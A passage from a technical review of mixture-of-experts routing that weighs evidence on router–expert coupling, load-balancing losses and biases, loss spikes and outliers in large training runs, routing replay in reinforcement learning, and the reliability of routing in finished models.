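The router and an expert normally learn from the same tokens. When a token with vector $x$ goes to expert $i$, the gradient for the router's row $i$ is a multiple of $x$. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) points out that the gradient for each row of the expert's input matrices is also a multiple of $x$. Under plain gradient descent, the router's row and the expert's rows therefore both accumulate weighted sums of the same token vectors. The paper calls this geometric coupling.

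OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B show traces of coupling between the router and the experts, with higher router scores accompanying stronger responses inside the selected expert. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, removing the direction of the router's row from the selected experts' inputs, without changing the routes, raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical comparison direction. Coupling makes routing fluctuation harmful because a token that changes experts moves to one whose weights were trained on other tokens.

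A balancing loss interferes with this process. It uses the softmax over all experts, so every token adds a multiple of its vector to every row of the router, even the rows of experts that didn't run. The rows therefore all pick up what the tokens have in common. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters, one with a balancing loss and the other with a balancing bias, and measured the average similarity between router rows in three layers. The similarity was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the bias.

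That looks like a large loss of specialisation, but a direction shared by all rows adds the same amount to every expert's score. It changes neither the ranking nor the softmax, though it can make the scores larger and so more vulnerable to rounding. The model with the balancing loss also had a z-loss, which likewise sends a gradient to every row, so the experiment can't tell which of the two made the rows similar. And the effect on prediction was small:

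| Routing rule | Training perplexity | Maximum violation |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss and z-loss | 15.09 | 0.526 |
| Bias and a per-sequence balancing loss | 15.03 | 0.102 |
| Bias only | 15.01 | 0.084 |
| Running averages and bias | 15.40 | 0.037 |

In the last model, the router has no learned weights. Each expert keeps a running average of the token vectors it has processed, and a token goes to the experts whose averages are closest in direction to its own vector, after adjustment by the bias. This router gets no gradient, yet perplexity is only 2.6 percent higher than with the learned router and the bias. With $k = 6$, the learned router's advantage was largest on rare words and on tokens for which the sixth and seventh experts were nearly tied. Gradients therefore seem to help most with unusual and borderline tokens, although Ahrac and colleagues tested only one model size.

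In *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss*, Lv, Ma and colleagues try to strengthen the coupling between the router and the experts directly. They treat each router row as a stand-in for the tokens its expert receives, add a little noise, and pass it through the experts. An extra loss trains each expert to respond more strongly to its own row than to the others.

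### The balancing bias as a price

The bias method avoids extra gradients, and Han and Zhong (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, explain why such a simple rule works. They start from an assignment problem: give every token $k$ experts and every expert the same number of tokens, while making the total of the selected scores as high as possible. Solving this exactly for every layer and batch would take too long. The bias method takes one step towards a solution after each batch:

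$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \epsilon_i\,(\bar A - A_i)$$

Here $A_i$ is the number of tokens that went to expert $i$, $\bar A$ is the number each expert would get if tokens were split evenly, and $\epsilon_i$ sets the step size. DeepSeek's rule chooses $\epsilon_i$ so that every nonzero step has the same size. Lowering a crowded expert's bias reduces the number of tokens routed to it.

If the scores stay fixed, tokens switch only from overloaded experts to underloaded ones, and once the loads are close to even they stay that way. Han and Zhong also analyse scores that vary randomly from batch to batch. With suitable shrinking step sizes, the total expected shortfall compared with the best fixed biases grows only logarithmically with the number of batches.

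These guarantees concern the router's scores, not the prediction loss. If the router gives too low a score to an expert that would process a token well, that expert is a poor match for the token in the assignment problem.

Han and Zhong also trained models with a billion parameters. Steps that shrank with the square root of the number of batches gave the lowest validation loss but the least even load, while a balancing loss gave the most even load but the highest validation loss. The result on load seems to contradict Ahrac and colleagues, whose balancing loss gave the least even load, but Han and Zhong's tuning had selected a weight of 1 for their balancing loss, a hundred times the value that Fedus and colleagues chose. Han and Zhong's ranking may also not hold for ordinary pretraining, because they trained for 100,000 training steps on about 100 million words, passing over the same text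 more than 200 times.

### Causes and symptoms

Some of these remedies remove the source of a problem, and others only limit its effects.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the routes | all later changes of route, good or bad | any poor routes learned before freezing |
| Teacher guidance | inconsistent grouping of tokens | no comparison with experts that did not run |
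| Float32 in the router | rounding errors | growth of the scores |
| Router z-loss | growth of the scores | uneven load |
| Balancing loss or bias | uneven load | the advantage that better-trained experts have |
| Balancing over more text | pressure to split up similar tokens | missing gradient |

The initial load imbalance can come from outside the router, when token vectors are too similar. Wang and colleagues propose keeping the vectors diverse to address this cause, whereas a bias only corrects the resulting imbalance.

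Correcting a cause late may not undo its effects. The researchers behind *Demons in the Detail* switched some models from local to global balancing during a run of 100,000 steps. The load-balancing loss quickly fell to nearly the level of a model balanced globally from the start, but perplexity did not:

| Sequences balanced together | Time of switch | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | none | 7.383 |
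| 2, then 512 | step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 | step 30,000 | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 | step 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | none | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 | step 50,000 | 7.373 |

A model that switched from local to global balancing after the first 10 percent of training recovered only about half the difference between the two methods. Individual tokens can therefore keep changing experts long after the broad division of work among experts has become hard to change. Good early routing can also be lost, since switching from global to local balancing for half of training erased almost all the benefit of starting with global balancing.

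## Evidence from large training runs

A full training run of a very large model uses thousands of processors for weeks, so developers rarely repeat one with a single setting changed. Their technical reports describe what went wrong and how the developers responded. These accounts show whether top-k routing works at full scale, but they are weaker evidence about causes than controlled experiments on smaller models.

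### A smooth run and a troubled one

In 2024, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The load stayed balanced enough that the system never dropped a token. DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format, which is even less precise than bfloat16, but kept the routers in higher precision. It reported no "irrecoverable" loss spikes, so the run may have had spikes from which training recovered unaided.

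DeepSeek's next generation of models was harder to train. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models: V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), and V4-Flash, with 284 billion (13 billion active). Each trained on at least 32 trillion tokens. Loss spikes kept recurring, and returning to an earlier saved copy of the model helped only temporarily. The spikes consistently coincided with outliers (extremely large values) in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the routing seemed to make the outliers worse.

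It is hard to say why V4 had more trouble than V3. Both use a balancing bias with a very weak per-sequence loss, but V4 is larger and has new attention blocks, new connections between layers, a different function for processing router scores, and Muon as its main optimiser. It also uses hash routing in its first three layers, where V3 had dense feed-forward blocks. The choice of experts in those layers isn't learned, so it could not become unstable, yet the spikes still occurred.

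### Choosing experts with older weights

In ordinary training, the same weights compute the token vectors and choose the experts, so a sudden change in the weights alters the routes immediately. DeepSeek broke this link with a method it calls Anticipatory Routing. With a delay of ten steps, chosen here for illustration, it works like this:

1. At step 90, the system fetches the text for step 100, runs it through the current network, and stores the experts that each token selects in each layer.
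2. Training continues, and the weights change ten more times.
3. At step 100, the network processes the text with its current weights but sends each token to the experts stored at step 90.

The extra pass through the network makes training about 20 percent slower while the method is on, so DeepSeek uses it only when the system detects a loss spike. The system then rolls training back a short way, uses the older routes for a period, and returns to normal. The total overhead is negligible, and DeepSeek reports no loss of model quality.

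DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why this works. One possibility is a feedback loop in which an outlier changes the token vectors, the new vectors change the routes, and training the experts on the new routes enlarges the outlier. Using older routes would delay that loop. It would not reduce the number of route changes in the long run, because each set of stored routes still reflects newer weights than the last, and it gives the router no information about unselected experts. If this explanation is right, the spikes came from how quickly routing reacted to the rest of the network, and the missing gradient was not the main problem.

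The report doesn't compare repeated restarts with and without the older routes, so it is unclear how much each part of the remedy contributed. Restarting can be enough for some kinds of spike. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese company StepFun describes spikes that often disappeared when it resumed training from a nearby saved copy. It traced them to rounding errors in one of Muon's calculations. Doing that calculation in float16, which is more precise than bfloat16, stopped the spikes.

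### Runaway values inside the experts

DeepSeek's other remedy limits the outliers directly. The experts in most recent models use a design called SwiGLU, which computes two sets of numbers from the token's vector, passes one set through a smooth function, and multiplies the two sets pair by pair. The function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, so if both numbers in a pair are 40, their product is about 1,600. DeepSeek capped the number that goes through the function at 10 and kept the other between −10 and 10, so no product could exceed 100.

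StepFun saw similar outliers in Step 3.5 Flash, which has 196 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active. In the deepest layers, the outputs of one or two experts grew rapidly while the typical expert's outputs stayed stable. This growth was not visible in the training loss. Rescaling the experts' weights only delayed it, but clipping the values inside the experts stopped it. StepFun attributes the problem partly to very common pairs of tokens. An expert that specialises in such a pair can keep increasing its output until it almost determines the prediction. With these and other precautions, the main run had one loss spike in 17.6 trillion tokens of pretraining.

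Routing can't fully explain outliers. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports them in the routed experts of the last three layers and in the last layer's shared expert, which processes every token regardless of routing. The developers introduced clipping partway through training, after obvious spikes. The loss rose briefly, then fell below that of the run without clipping.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test of the routing explanation. In a preliminary run, the loss spiked sharply as the outputs of the mixture-of-experts layers grew rapidly, a problem that smaller models had not shown. The developers first tried adding a router z-loss and replacing the balancing loss with a balancing bias. Neither change fixed the instability, though they kept the bias, which improved benchmark scores. Applying a z-loss to the layers' outputs, instead of to the router scores, kept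 the outputs small and prevented the spike.

This suggests that large expert outputs can destabilise training even when engineers have dealt with load imbalance and large router scores. It doesn't rule out top-k selection as a cause, because every version of the model used it. It also doesn't show that the outputs would have grown in a dense model of the same size.

*Motif 3* (2026) raises an objection to clipping, a common remedy for instability. Once a value passes the clipping limit, a small change in it no longer changes the output, so the gradient through that value is zero. Clipping therefore removes some of the gradient even for selected experts.

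Rounding token counts can also interfere with balancing. Bfloat16 can represent every whole number only up to 256, and between 4,096 and 8,192 it rounds to the nearest multiple of 32. A balancing bias depends on how many tokens each expert received, so errors in the count become errors in the bias. The InfiX-V1 developers therefore keep these counts in float32, along with the router's weights and scores.

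### Failed runs behind a smooth one

The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states in its abstract that training had no loss spikes, which is true of the final run, but the first few runs failed. Each layer of the model has 256 routed experts, and 4 of them process each token. In the failed runs, the loss fell normally at first and the load looked roughly balanced. Later the routing drifted, the maximum violation suddenly climbed, and some experts collapsed. The loss and benchmark scores stopped improving.

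Arcee, the American company that built the model, tried a lower learning rate and two changes to the normalisation layers. Each helped for a while, but the collapse returned. Short of time, the engineers then made six changes at once:

- a new rule for updating the balancing bias
- bfloat16 in place of an 8-bit number format
- a small z-loss on the model's output
- a weak balancing loss on each sequence
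- six dense layers at the start instead of three
- a mask that stops tokens from attending to other documents packed into the same sequence

The load then stayed balanced for the rest of training. This result doesn't show which changes were necessary. The z-loss probably wasn't necessary, at least at first, because a bug had set its weight to zero. The engineers turned it on during training when the largest output scores kept growing, and had to use a hundredth of the planned weight because larger values destabilised the model.

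The new bias rule addresses a specific weakness. DeepSeek's rule moves each bias by a fixed amount, whether its expert is 1 percent or 50 percent overloaded, so the biases never settle. Arcee's rule makes the step depend on the size of the imbalance:

$$v_i = \frac{\bar n - n_i}{\bar n}, \qquad \text{step}_i = \lambda \tanh(2v_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens sent to expert $i$, $\bar n$ is its average over experts, and $\lambda$ is the maximum step, which Arcee set to 0.0005. An expert that receives 50 percent more tokens than average gets 76 percent of the maximum step, and one that receives 1 percent more gets 2 percent. The rule also centres the steps around zero and averages them over time to reduce noise. In preliminary tests, a version without the upper limit balanced the load faster at first but caused instability later.

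The idea fits Han and Zhong's analysis, where the strongest guarantee required steps to shrink over time. But Arcee had tested the rule only briefly, at a very small scale, before using it in the full run. DeepSeek-V3 and Step 3.5 Flash both trained smoothly with fixed steps of 0.001, so the older rule doesn't always lead to collapse.

The Motif 3 developers also had to repair routing during training. They gave the earliest mixture-of-experts layers a stronger balancing loss because those layers were the most prone to imbalance. When a layer's routing collapsed, they replaced its router weights and balancing biases with those of a neighbouring layer that used its experts evenly, after which no further collapse occurred.

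This worked even though the copied router had learned alongside a different set of experts. Token vectors in neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the copied router could still group tokens sensibly, and the experts could then adapt to their new groups. Grouter also relied on experts adapting in this way, since it used the routes from one router in every layer of a new model. In Motif 3, at least, a collapsed router could recover, but only after the engineers intervened from outside gradient descent.

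Token counts would not have revealed every failure. StepFun, like Jin and colleagues, found experts whose outputs and weights shrank to almost nothing while the router kept sending them tokens. It attributes this to a poor balance between the outputs of the shared and routed experts, and to load balancing over too little text. It now recommends monitoring the size of each expert's outputs and weights.

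### When two programs choose different experts

A balanced load in pretraining doesn't guarantee balance later. In *CIPHER-MoE*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V4 models on operations research problems. In V4-Flash, 10 percent of the experts received more than 88 percent of the assignments. V4-Pro ran out of memory before completing one step.

Reinforcement learning, which many developers use after pretraining to improve reasoning, adds a different problem. The model writes several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Developers usually use one program to generate the answers quickly and another to train the model. Even with identical weights, the two programs give slightly different results because they add numbers in different orders and round the intermediate results.

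A tiny numerical difference usually stays small in a dense model, but a top-k router can magnify it. In the four-expert example, suppose the generating program scores experts 2 and 3 at 1.0000 and 0.9999, and rounding reverses their order in the training program. Expert 3 then replaces expert 2, and the output jumps however small the rounding error was.

This distorts the update. A common family of training methods multiplies the update for each token $y_t$ by the ratio

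$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability that the current model gives the token and $\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$ is the probability before the latest updates. The ratio is meant to correct for the fact that an older version of the model wrote the answer. But both probabilities come from the training program, and the generating program may have given the token a quite different probability. The gradient may also go to experts that played no part in writing the token.

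Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured the mismatch in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with the inference program, then processed the same text with the training program. About 10 percent of the routers' choices differed, and 94 percent of tokens were routed differently in at least one layer. The divergence between the two programs' token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the sparse model as in the dense one.

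### Replaying the routes

The remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, Rollout Routing Replay or R3, stores the experts chosen during generation and makes the training program use them. The training program still computes its own gate weights:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{h_i^{\text{train}}}}{\sum_{j \in T_{\text{gen}}} e^{h_j^{\text{train}}}} \quad \text{for } i \in T_{\text{gen}}$$

Here $T_{\text{gen}}$ is the route from generation, and $h_i^{\text{train}}$ is expert $i$'s router score in the training program. The router therefore keeps its usual gradient for the selected experts and gets none for the others. In the measurement above, replay cut the divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level, and slowed training by 3.45 percent.

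Ma and colleagues then trained models with and without replay. GRPO, the basic method in these tests, compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question. TIS corrects for the differences between the two programs' probabilities. GSPO, from the Qwen team, replaces the ratio for each token with one for the whole answer. The table shows each run's best test score and, in brackets, the step at which training collapsed.

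| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO with TIS | GSPO | GRPO with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B, mathematics, 8 updates per batch | 48.84 (120) | – | 66.76 | 68.05 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-30B, mathematics, 1 update per batch | 62.23 (60) | 66.24 (105) | – | 71.83 |
| Qwen3-30B base model, mathematics, 1 update per batch | 61.69 (105) | 69.22 | – | 70.73 |
| Qwen3-30B, software engineering | 31.80 (90) | – | – | 38.60 |
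| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | 23.55 (100) | – | – | 26.43 |

GRPO collapsed in all five settings without replay and in none with it. DeepSeek-V2-Lite collapsed at step 100 without replay, but reached its best score at step 235 with it. These matched comparisons are much stronger evidence than a record of one large run. They show that changes in routing can determine whether a run is stable, at least with GRPO.

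The scores are less conclusive than the collapses. Ma and colleagues tested each Qwen mathematics model every five steps and reported the best result, so longer runs had more chances to score well. They also appear to have done only one run per combination.

GSPO shows that replay isn't the only way to avoid collapse. It uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

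where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If a change of route doubles one token's ratio in an answer of 10,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole answer rises by only 0.007 percent. GSPO didn't collapse even though the routes still differed. Adding replay raised its score from 66.76 to 69.00.

The GSPO team had also introduced an earlier form of replay, which stores the routes the training program computes just before an update. This removes route changes caused by the update but not the differences between the two programs.

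### How much of the instability is due to routing

*Relax* (2026) tested replay on the same Qwen model in two training systems. Replay reduced the mismatch in token probabilities by about 38 percent in both, but the reward rose along the same path with and without it. A mismatch therefore doesn't always make training collapse, or even slow it down.

*Stale but Stable* (2026) compares matched runs in which the generating model lags behind the training model. Replay helped most with GSPO, which scored 34.00 at a lag of 1 and 33.13 at a lag of 8. According to the paper, these results don't establish a single cause.

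StepFun offers a possible explanation for the disagreement. It adds up the router's probabilities for the selected experts and averages the totals. In its preliminary experiments, only models with a low average needed replay or similarly strong measures to stay stable. A low average means the unselected experts hold much of the probability, so some are more likely to be close to the cutoff. StepFun's own method also discards tokens whose probabilities differ between the two programs by more than a factor of two, and whole answers that have drifted too far.

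Replay has become common nevertheless. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek has used it since a March 2025 version of V3 and found it crucial for stable reinforcement learning. That was months before Ma and colleagues published R3. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning framework that offers R3 as an optional setting. Storing the routes takes some space. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers and uses 8 experts per token, a 10,000-token answer requires storing 3.84 million expert indices.

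Developers can also remove the numerical differences at their source. For V4, DeepSeek built software that gives bitwise identical results in training and inference. This prevents rounding from changing the routes when the weights are the same, but routes can still change once the model being trained has been updated beyond the version that generated the answers.

Replay fixes the routes, which deals with the jumps caused by top-k selection but may make the missing gradient slightly worse. *PR2* (2026) points out that replay can keep the gradient from reaching experts that the updated router would now select.

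StepFun froze the routers completely during the 750 billion tokens of training that followed pretraining, and again during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. The experts continued to adapt in both stages.

### What weight the records can bear

Reports on large pretraining runs include few matched controls, and developers often change the optimiser, number format and data along with the routing. Failed runs are also easy to leave out of such reports. Arcee described its own, but not in the abstract. DeepSeek's estimate of $5.6 million for training V3 excludes earlier research and test runs, so it doesn't show how many attempts came before the successful one.

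A smooth loss curve is limited evidence that training had no internal problems, even in the run it describes. StepFun's experts developed extreme outputs without visibly affecting the loss, and in their audit, Jin and colleagues found collapsed layers in several released models that work well.

Several companies have nevertheless completed large training runs with this design, though some runs needed rollbacks or repairs. StepFun's comparison of open-weight models includes Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash with 309 billion parameters, GLM-4.5 with 355 billion, DeepSeek-V3.2 with 671 billion and Kimi K2 with just over a trillion. All are sparse mixtures of experts, as is the larger V4-Pro.

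The remedies in these accounts mostly limit extreme values, improve numerical precision, balance the load, or hold the routes steady. None gives the router information about how an unselected expert would have performed. This is good evidence that developers can finish training a very large model without supplying the missing gradient, but much weaker evidence that the gradient doesn't matter, because a run can finish smoothly and still produce a worse model than better routing would have. Developers also have a strong reason to accept some loss of quality from imperfect routing, since V4-Pro uses only about 3 percent of its parameters for each token.

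## Tests of finished models: does the router choose well, and consistently?

To find out whether a finished model's router chooses good routes, researchers have to run experts that it rejected and compare the results.

### Other routes through a frozen model

Yoon and colleagues did this with four finished models. They had each model solve hard competition problems from the MATH dataset and kept the solutions with correct final answers. Then they went through these solutions token by token, leaving the model's weights unchanged. At a given layer, they took the 32 experts with the highest router scores, added random noise to those scores, and selected the top $k$. Repeating this 32 times gave 32 alternative routes that took no more computation than the router's own. For each of these routes and the router's own, they recalculated the gate weights, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the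 probability it gave to the solution's next token.

The tokens fall into three groups according to their average probability under the alternative routes. In the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, this average was above 90 percent for 78.7 percent of tokens. On these easy tokens, the choice of route hardly mattered, because the router's route gave the next token a probability of 99.6 percent and the best route gave it 99.8 percent. Another 14.3 percent of tokens had an average between 50 and 90 percent, and on these the router's route gave 77.9 percent and the best route 88.9 percent. The hardest 6.9 percent had an average of 50 percent or less, and on these the router's route gave 40.2 percent and the best route 60.6 percent. The router's route was the best of the 33 for only 0.8 percent of these hard tokens.

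The other models had similar gaps on hard tokens in their last layers:

| Model | Hard tokens | Router's route is best | Router's route is in the top ten | Gap to the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.9% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 20.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.8% | 1.8% | 44.8% | 11.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9% | 0.6% | 26.2% | 24.9 points |
| OLMoE | 14.8% | 6.4% | 59.0% | 20.8 points |
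| Uniform random pick | – | 3.0% | 30.3% | – |

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gap was smaller in the first layer (11.4 points) and the middle layer (12.8 points). Later layers can compensate for a poor choice in these layers, which may explain the smaller gap.

### How much of the gap is hindsight

These gaps compare a route fixed in advance with the best of 33 routes, picked after the next token is known. Such a comparison would almost always show a gap, even if no route were generally better than the others. For example, if the 33 probabilities varied randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would exceed the average by about 21 points.

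Qwen's router picks the best of the 33 routes 0.8 percent of the time, while a uniformly random pick would do so about 3 percent of the time. Yet its route is in the top ten slightly more often than chance. This is probably because the alternatives are noisy versions of the router's own route, which therefore tends to fall near the middle of the group and is rarely the best or the worst, so the 0.8 percent is weak evidence that the router chooses worse than chance. Yoon and colleagues call the router uninformative on hard tokens. That fits DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but OLMoE's router does clearly better than chance on both measures.

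Which route scores best also depends on chance in the text. Suppose the model is about to write either "so" or "thus", each with a probability of 40 percent, and both lead to the right answer. Some routes make "so" more likely and others make "thus" more likely. The best of the 33 routes will be one that favours whichever word the model happens to write, even though neither word is better.

In fact, if a model samples text from its own probabilities $p$, no alternative route fixed in advance can predict that text better on average. For any other set of probabilities $q$,

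$$\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) \;\le\; \sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

Yoon and colleagues kept only correct solutions, so tokens that lead to correct answers are more common in their text than in an unfiltered sample, and a route that favours those tokens could be truly better. But if most of a model's attempts at a problem succeed, removing the incorrect ones changes the text very little. They acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the next token was "a fortunate sample".

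A simple control would be to pick one of the sampled routes in advance, treat it as the router's choice, and measure its gap to the best of the 33. If that gap were also about 20 points, the original result would mainly show how much routes differ. Researchers could also repeat the test on incorrect solutions. If some route raised the next token's probability just as much there, a higher probability would not be a sign of better reasoning.

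The fairest test would separate picking a route from scoring it. At a hard token, the model would write many continuations under each candidate route. Researchers would use half of them to find the route with the most correct answers, and the other half to compare that route with the one the router chose. This would take a lot of computation, but a sample of hard tokens would be enough.

The existing experiment shows that the choice of route can strongly affect the prediction on a small share of tokens, but not how often a router could have predicted which route was better. The reference router of Falke and colleagues avoids the hindsight problem because they fixed its rule before training. It beat every learned router they tried. However, their model's experts had trained with that rule from the start, so the result doesn't show whether a finished model contains better routes than those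 it uses.

### Retraining only the last router

Yoon and colleagues also ran a test that ruled out any benefit from hindsight. For each model, they retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001 percent of the parameters, on about 2,200 correct MATH solutions. They then tested it on different problems.

For each token to which the model gives a probability below about 90 percent, their procedure samples alternative routes and finds the one with the lowest loss. If that route has a lower loss than the current one, training raises the scores of the experts that appear only in the better route and lowers the scores of those that appear only in the current route. This supplies some of the information that the router's usual gradient lacks. The finished model uses ordinary top-k routing.

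Each model wrote 160 answers to each of 90 problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. The measure was pass@K, the probability that at least one of K answers is correct. For both Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, the retrained router scored slightly higher at most values of K, and the 95 percent confidence bands did not overlap for some of them. Yoon and colleagues present this as a "minimal existence check", not as a practical method.

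Even that modest conclusion is tentative, because the confidence bands account for randomness in the models' answers but not for the choice of problems or for randomness in retraining. The experiment also did not include a comparison with ordinary gradient training of the same router on the same solutions, which might have produced the same gain without any information about unselected experts.

The retrained Qwen router's choices on the original model's competition solutions are also puzzling. It chose the best of 33 routes for 1.9 percent of hard tokens, up from 0.6 percent before retraining, but the average probability its routes gave to hard tokens fell from 37.5 to 35.0 percent. The two groups of hard tokens differ slightly because the new router produces different alternatives. Over all tokens, the average probability hardly changed, from about 89.6 to 89.8 percent. The router apparently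 learned little that helped it predict hard tokens better, as we would expect if many of the "better" routes had been better only by chance.

Changing only the routers also has limits, because better routing can't supply knowledge that the experts don't have. *Routing by Analogy* (2026) compares router-only training with ordinary fine-tuning of OLMoE, averaging results over several seeds. On MMLU, router-only training scored 45.7 percent and ordinary fine-tuning 46.2 percent, a difference well within the spread between seeds. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, router-only training scored 31.6 percent and ordinary fine-tuning 38.3 percent.

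### Searching for better routes at test time

Other researchers leave the router unchanged and adjust its choices separately for each question. *C3PO* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) starts with a collection of reference questions that the model answers correctly. For each new question, it finds the three most similar reference questions, then adjusts the new question's routing weights in ten gradient steps so that the same weights would give a low loss on those three. It changes only the last token's routing in the last five layers, and considers only the 20 highest-scoring experts in each layer.

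The table shows average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks. In-context learning puts similar solved questions into the prompt. The last column is an upper bound, obtained by using the correct answer to adjust the routing.

| Model | Unchanged | In-context learning | C3PO | Using the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 69.9 | 73.7 | 79.2 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 66.4 | 69.5 | 74.4 | 80.8 |

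The hindsight problem is extreme for the upper bound, which adjusts up to 100 numbers per question to produce a known answer. The C3PO column is better evidence because the method never uses the test question's answer. C3PO uses labelled examples that the router never had, but so does in-context learning, which gained less than half as much.

C3PO changed the experts' gate weights as well as the choice of experts, so the gain doesn't come only from choosing different ones. On average, 71 percent of the eight experts that OLMoE used after the adjustment were among its original eight. Adjusting all 16 layers worked less well than adjusting only the last five.

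The gains also depend on the setting. *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested C3PO on tasks in which the model writes out its answer, using 100 reference questions per dataset instead of thousands. Average accuracy rose from 33.6 to 34.3 percent for OLMoE, but fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and from 41.8 to 39.8 percent for Qwen1.5-MoE.

Their own method needs no reference questions. It adds an adjustable number to each expert's router score and trains these numbers, in five steps, to predict the text so far, repeating the training after every 128 new tokens. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 to 2.7 points across the three models. The largest gains were on HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems, where OLMoE's 5.5-point improvement means nine more problems solved. The results also depend on which layers the method adjusts most. In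 DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it gives more weight to layers where it measures higher router confidence. Adjusting all layers or a random selection instead left average accuracy slightly below that of the unchanged model.

These results are fairly good evidence that better routing could make finished models somewhat more accurate. But both methods use extra computation on every question, so the results don't show that an ordinary router could have found the better routes without it.

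### Do separate training runs agree?

A router can also be unreliable in that repeating its training gives a different model. *MoE Pretraining* (Xin, 2026) measured this in 80 small training runs. The main model had 25 million parameters, 16 experts per layer and $k = 4$, and trained on 20 million tokens. Xin compared it with a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

In some pairs of runs, Xin used the same seed, data and settings but divided the work among processors differently. This changed only the order in which the computers added numbers, which affects rounding. The table shows the KL divergence between the final models' predictions, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical.

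| Difference between two runs | Sparse model | Dense model |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | 0.350 | 0.365 |
| New division of work, float32 | 0.280 | 0.043 |
| New division of work, float16 | 0.284 | 0.206 |

In the sparse model, rounding alone had 80 percent of the effect of a new seed. Changing one weight by the smallest possible amount had the same effect. By the end of training in float32, 92 percent of routes differed in at least one expert. Early in training, almost all the routes that changed were near-ties, where the last expert selected and the first one left out had nearly equal scores. These changes then altered the experts' updates, which changed further routes.

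Yet Xin found no difference in quality. The validation losses of float32 runs that divided the work differently ranged from 4.576 to 4.610, about the same spread as between new seeds. In both the sparse and the dense model, two seeds agreed on the most likely next token at 66 percent of positions. Top-k routing therefore made a particular model much harder to reproduce, but there was no sign that it made the random seed matter more.

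*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) supports this with five seeds each for a dense and a sparse model with 50 million active parameters. The standard deviation of the loss across seeds was 0.01 for both models on general web text. On code, where the loss varied most among the ten text sources, it was 0.06 for the dense model and 0.05 for the sparse one.

Xin also varied the number of experts while keeping the total and active size fixed. As the number of experts increased from 8 to 64, the share of near-ties rose from 2.7 to 23.3 percent, and the share of routes that differed after a new division of work rose from 68 to almost 100 percent. Part of the increase in differing routes is due to the way they are counted, because layers with 64 experts select 16 instead of 2, and a route counts as different if even one selected expert changes. But the difference in predictions stayed at about 80 percent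 of the seed effect, so many of the extra route changes had little effect on the output.

It isn't clear that we should expect different runs to use the same experts in the same way. *PRISM* (2026) describes a vision model trained to imitate several teacher models. Once the experts from different seeds were matched up, similar groups of experts handled each teacher in every run, most clearly in the early and middle layers. Some agreement is inevitable because matching pairs the experts that look most alike. Still, the result suggests that runs can divide the work in similar ways even when their experts are numbered differently.

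Small datasets can produce much larger differences. In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), one model's accuracy on a small emotion-recognition dataset ranged from 58.2 to 71.6 percent over six seeds. Some of its layers effectively used fewer than two of their seven experts, but using the experts more evenly did not improve accuracy. Poor routing was therefore probably not the main reason for the variation.

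Developers rarely train a large language model twice, so there is little evidence on how the random seed affects routing in these models. Xin's models were trained on about a millionth as much text as Qwen3-30B-A3B, and agreement between seeds could rise or fall with longer training.

### Quantisation changes many routes

Engineers often compress a finished model by quantisation, which stores its weights with fewer bits. The resulting errors alter the token vectors and therefore the router scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares Qwen3-30B-A3B with a 4-bit version. In an average layer, 31 percent of tokens got a different top expert, and 87 percent had at least one change among their eight experts. The router's weights were not quantised, so the changes came entirely from errors elsewhere in the model.

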